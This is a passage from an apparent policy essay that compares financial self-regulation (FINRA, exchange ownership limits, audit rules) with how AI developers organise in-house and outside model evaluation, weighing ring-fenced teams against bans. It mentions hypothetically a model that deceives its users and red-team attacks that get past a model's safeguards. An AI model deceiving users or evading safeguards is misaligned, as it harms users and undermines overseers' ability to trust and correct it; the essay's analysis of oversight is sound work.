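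The 2007 merger that created FINRA was mainly meant to spare brokers that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) from having two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. It also moved the exchange's supervision of brokers out of a corporate group that had become a for-profit, publicly traded company the year before. The NYSE continued to monitor trading on its own market, handed much of this work to FINRA in 2010, and took much of it back in 2016.

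No study seems to isolate the effect of these changes on the quality of supervision. A simple comparison of Nasdaq before and after the sale would mislead because so much else changed. Market makers returned to odd eighths in 1994, six years before the NASD began selling Nasdaq. The 1996 settlement required more spending on surveillance, new SEC rules in 1997 exposed market makers to more competition from customers' orders, and prices moved to cents in 2001.

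Selling Nasdaq removed one bad incentive, the NASD's interest as an owner in protecting Nasdaq's income. But it did not prevent the failures over Stanford and Madoff, which had more to do with skill and evidence than with ownership. FINRA still depends on fees from the brokers it supervises, who also elect some of its board members.

Limits on ownership are a milder remedy. As the large stock exchanges became shareholder-owned companies, the SEC approved rules that generally bar a broker-dealer from owning more than 20% of an exchange it trades on. In 2004 the SEC proposed making this limit a general regulation, and in 2010 the CFTC proposed a similar limit for derivatives exchanges, but neither adopted its proposal. Susquehanna's 45% stake in the derivatives exchange Rothera would be more than twice the limit for stock exchanges.

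A 20% limit stops one trading firm from dominating an exchange, but several firms can still own one together, as banks, brokers and trading firms do with the stock exchange MEMX. Shared ownership dilutes each firm's influence, but it doesn't help if the owners all want the same thing, as Nasdaq's market makers did when they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths. There is no good evidence on whether the limits have improved supervision.

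### What evaluators can do from inside

An exchange can usually replace an affiliated market maker if outside firms are willing to quote, but a developer would find its in-house evaluators much harder to replace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers fund, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its members have an obvious interest in controlling their own testing, but they are right that in-house teams usually know the models and how the company built them better than outsiders do.

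In-house evaluators can also test a model while it is still in training. Suppose training lasts twelve weeks and a dangerous ability appears in the fifth. A team that tests the latest version every week could find it by the sixth week. An outside evaluator that receives the finished model in week 12 and needs four weeks to test it would report in week 16. If the developer's staff start using the model as soon as training ends, they will have used it for a month before anyone warns them. In-house evaluators could also ask whoever controls staff access to delay that use.

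An in-house team can also help fix the problems it finds. If a model deceives its users in one kind of task, the evaluators can look through the training data with the engineers, suggest a change and test the result within days. They may also notice when a reassuring score comes from a broken tool, because they know how the company's software normally behaves.

Thurnherr and colleagues list developers' conflicts of interest and the information and skill that evaluations require among the main challenges in deciding who should develop evaluations. A ban on in-house evaluation would address the conflicts of interest but worsen the shortage of information and skill. Some evaluators would probably join the teams that train models instead of moving to an outside organization, and those who moved would gradually become less familiar with the developer's systems.

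The developer would also know less about its own models, and its engineers could repeat a mistake in the next model because nobody had tested for it in the last one. A careless developer might welcome the ban, since executives are hard to blame for ignoring a danger that no employee was allowed to look for. Outside evaluators would lose evidence too. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, relied heavily on tests that Anthropic had run.

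Embedded evaluators could provide some of these benefits if they had access throughout training. But they would still need the developer's engineers to make the changes, and there are not yet enough evaluators to work inside every developer all the time.

### Improving a model and assuring others

The case for in-house evaluators is strongest for testing that helps a developer improve its model, and much weaker for testing that assures other people they can rely on it. The same software can serve both purposes, but the two kinds of testing need different conditions.

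| | Testing to improve | Testing to assure |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the results | Engineers and executives | Customers, regulators and the public |
| When it is most useful | Throughout training | Before wide internal use, release or a major change |
| What a failure leads to | A repair | A warning to others, and perhaps a delay |
| Test questions | Engineers may study them | Engineers should not see them while the test is in use |
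| Who should have the final word | The developer | Someone the developer does not control |

Suppose an in-house team finds 100 ways to get past a model's safeguards, and engineers block 95 of them. The team can truthfully report that only 5% of the attacks still work. Now suppose an outside team invents 100 new attacks and 30 succeed. Engineers can use the 5% figure to see how much of the known problem they have fixed, but the 30% figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do. A developer that published only the 5% figure would mislead people, even though the figure is accurate.

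Companies already divide financial checks in this way. They employ internal auditors to find weaknesses in their accounts and controls, and listed companies hire a separate firm to give an opinion that investors can rely on. Since 2002, US law has barred that firm from keeping the company's books or running its internal audit. The outside auditors may use the internal auditors' work but remain responsible for their own opinion.

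Ownership alone doesn't determine which kind of testing an evaluator is doing. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can confirm the developer's work, test its conclusions with different methods, or supplement its staff or expertise. The last is mostly improvement work, even when a separately owned company does it. If a developer hires outside biologists to design a test because it employs none, it shouldn't present their involvement as independent assurance.

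In-house results can still contribute to assurance if an outsider checks them. The forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that replication often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in running the original test or scores that change with small differences in wording. To repeat a test, the outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the forum says are often hard to provide.

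An outside evaluator can also become too involved in improving the models it tests. If it recommends a fix and later tests the fixed model, it is partly judging its own advice. Having different people run the second test would help, though a small evaluator may not have enough staff.

### Sell, ban or ring-fence

A government that wanted separate ownership could order developers to sell their evaluators. This would be simplest for a company such as Promptfoo, which had its own product and customers before OpenAI agreed to buy it. An in-house red team has no product or customers of its own, so if a developer turned it into an independent company, its only client at first would probably be its former owner, much as the NASD continued to work for Nasdaq under contract. A rival developer might be willing to buy the team, but that would create another conflict of interest.

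The developer would also need to replace the team, because it can't train a safe model without testing it. The government would then have to ban the replacement, which would do real harm, or allow it, in which case the sale would have done little except add an outside evaluator.

Stopping developers from buying evaluation companies would be less disruptive, since nobody would have to break up an existing team. It would also protect the small supply of independent evaluators. Suppose ten organizations can test for a certain danger, and three developers each buy one. Regulators would then have only seven independent ones to choose from, and the owners' rivals may be reluctant to show their models to the other three.

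The ban would make it harder for new evaluators to raise money, because investors are more willing to fund a start-up that a large company might later buy, and developers are among the most likely buyers. A developer could avoid the ban by hiring most of an evaluator's staff without buying the company. Partial stakes would need their own rule, such as a 20% limit on all shares, voting or not, though the exact figure would be arbitrary.

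An exception like the CFTC's could reduce these costs. A developer could buy an evaluation company if the company stopped offering assurance about the developer's models and an outside body checked that the developer could not access rivals' confidential information. OpenAI could then use Promptfoo's software to find and fix weaknesses, but not to vouch for its own agents.

The remaining option is to keep a ring-fenced team inside the developer and use a separately owned evaluator for assurance. The ring fence would include several safeguards that financial firms use, such as a budget that product managers can't cut, a direct line to the board and protection for drafts. The in-house team would test throughout training and could ask for a pause. The outside evaluator would check a sample of the team's results and run its own tests before the developer used the model widely inside the company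 or released it.

This arrangement keeps most of the benefits of in-house evaluation and is probably the best of the three. It is also the most expensive to run, because two teams would compete for the same scarce experts, and the developer could usually pay more. The outside evaluator would need enough access and time, since otherwise the developer could present a quick review as a full second opinion. The ring fence might also weaken if the in-house evaluators worked with engineers every day and came to share their confidence in the model. But if the evaluators could no longer talk freely to engineers, they would lose much of what makes them useful.

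Even if developers kept their in-house teams, a default ban like the CFTC's could still apply to claims of assurance. An owned evaluator's finding that a model is safe would not count as independent assurance unless an outside evaluator had repeated the important tests and agreed with the conclusion. The exception would have to be narrower than the CFTC's because an owned evaluator can't provide independence when no outsider is available, whereas an affiliated market maker can still provide a price when no outsider will.
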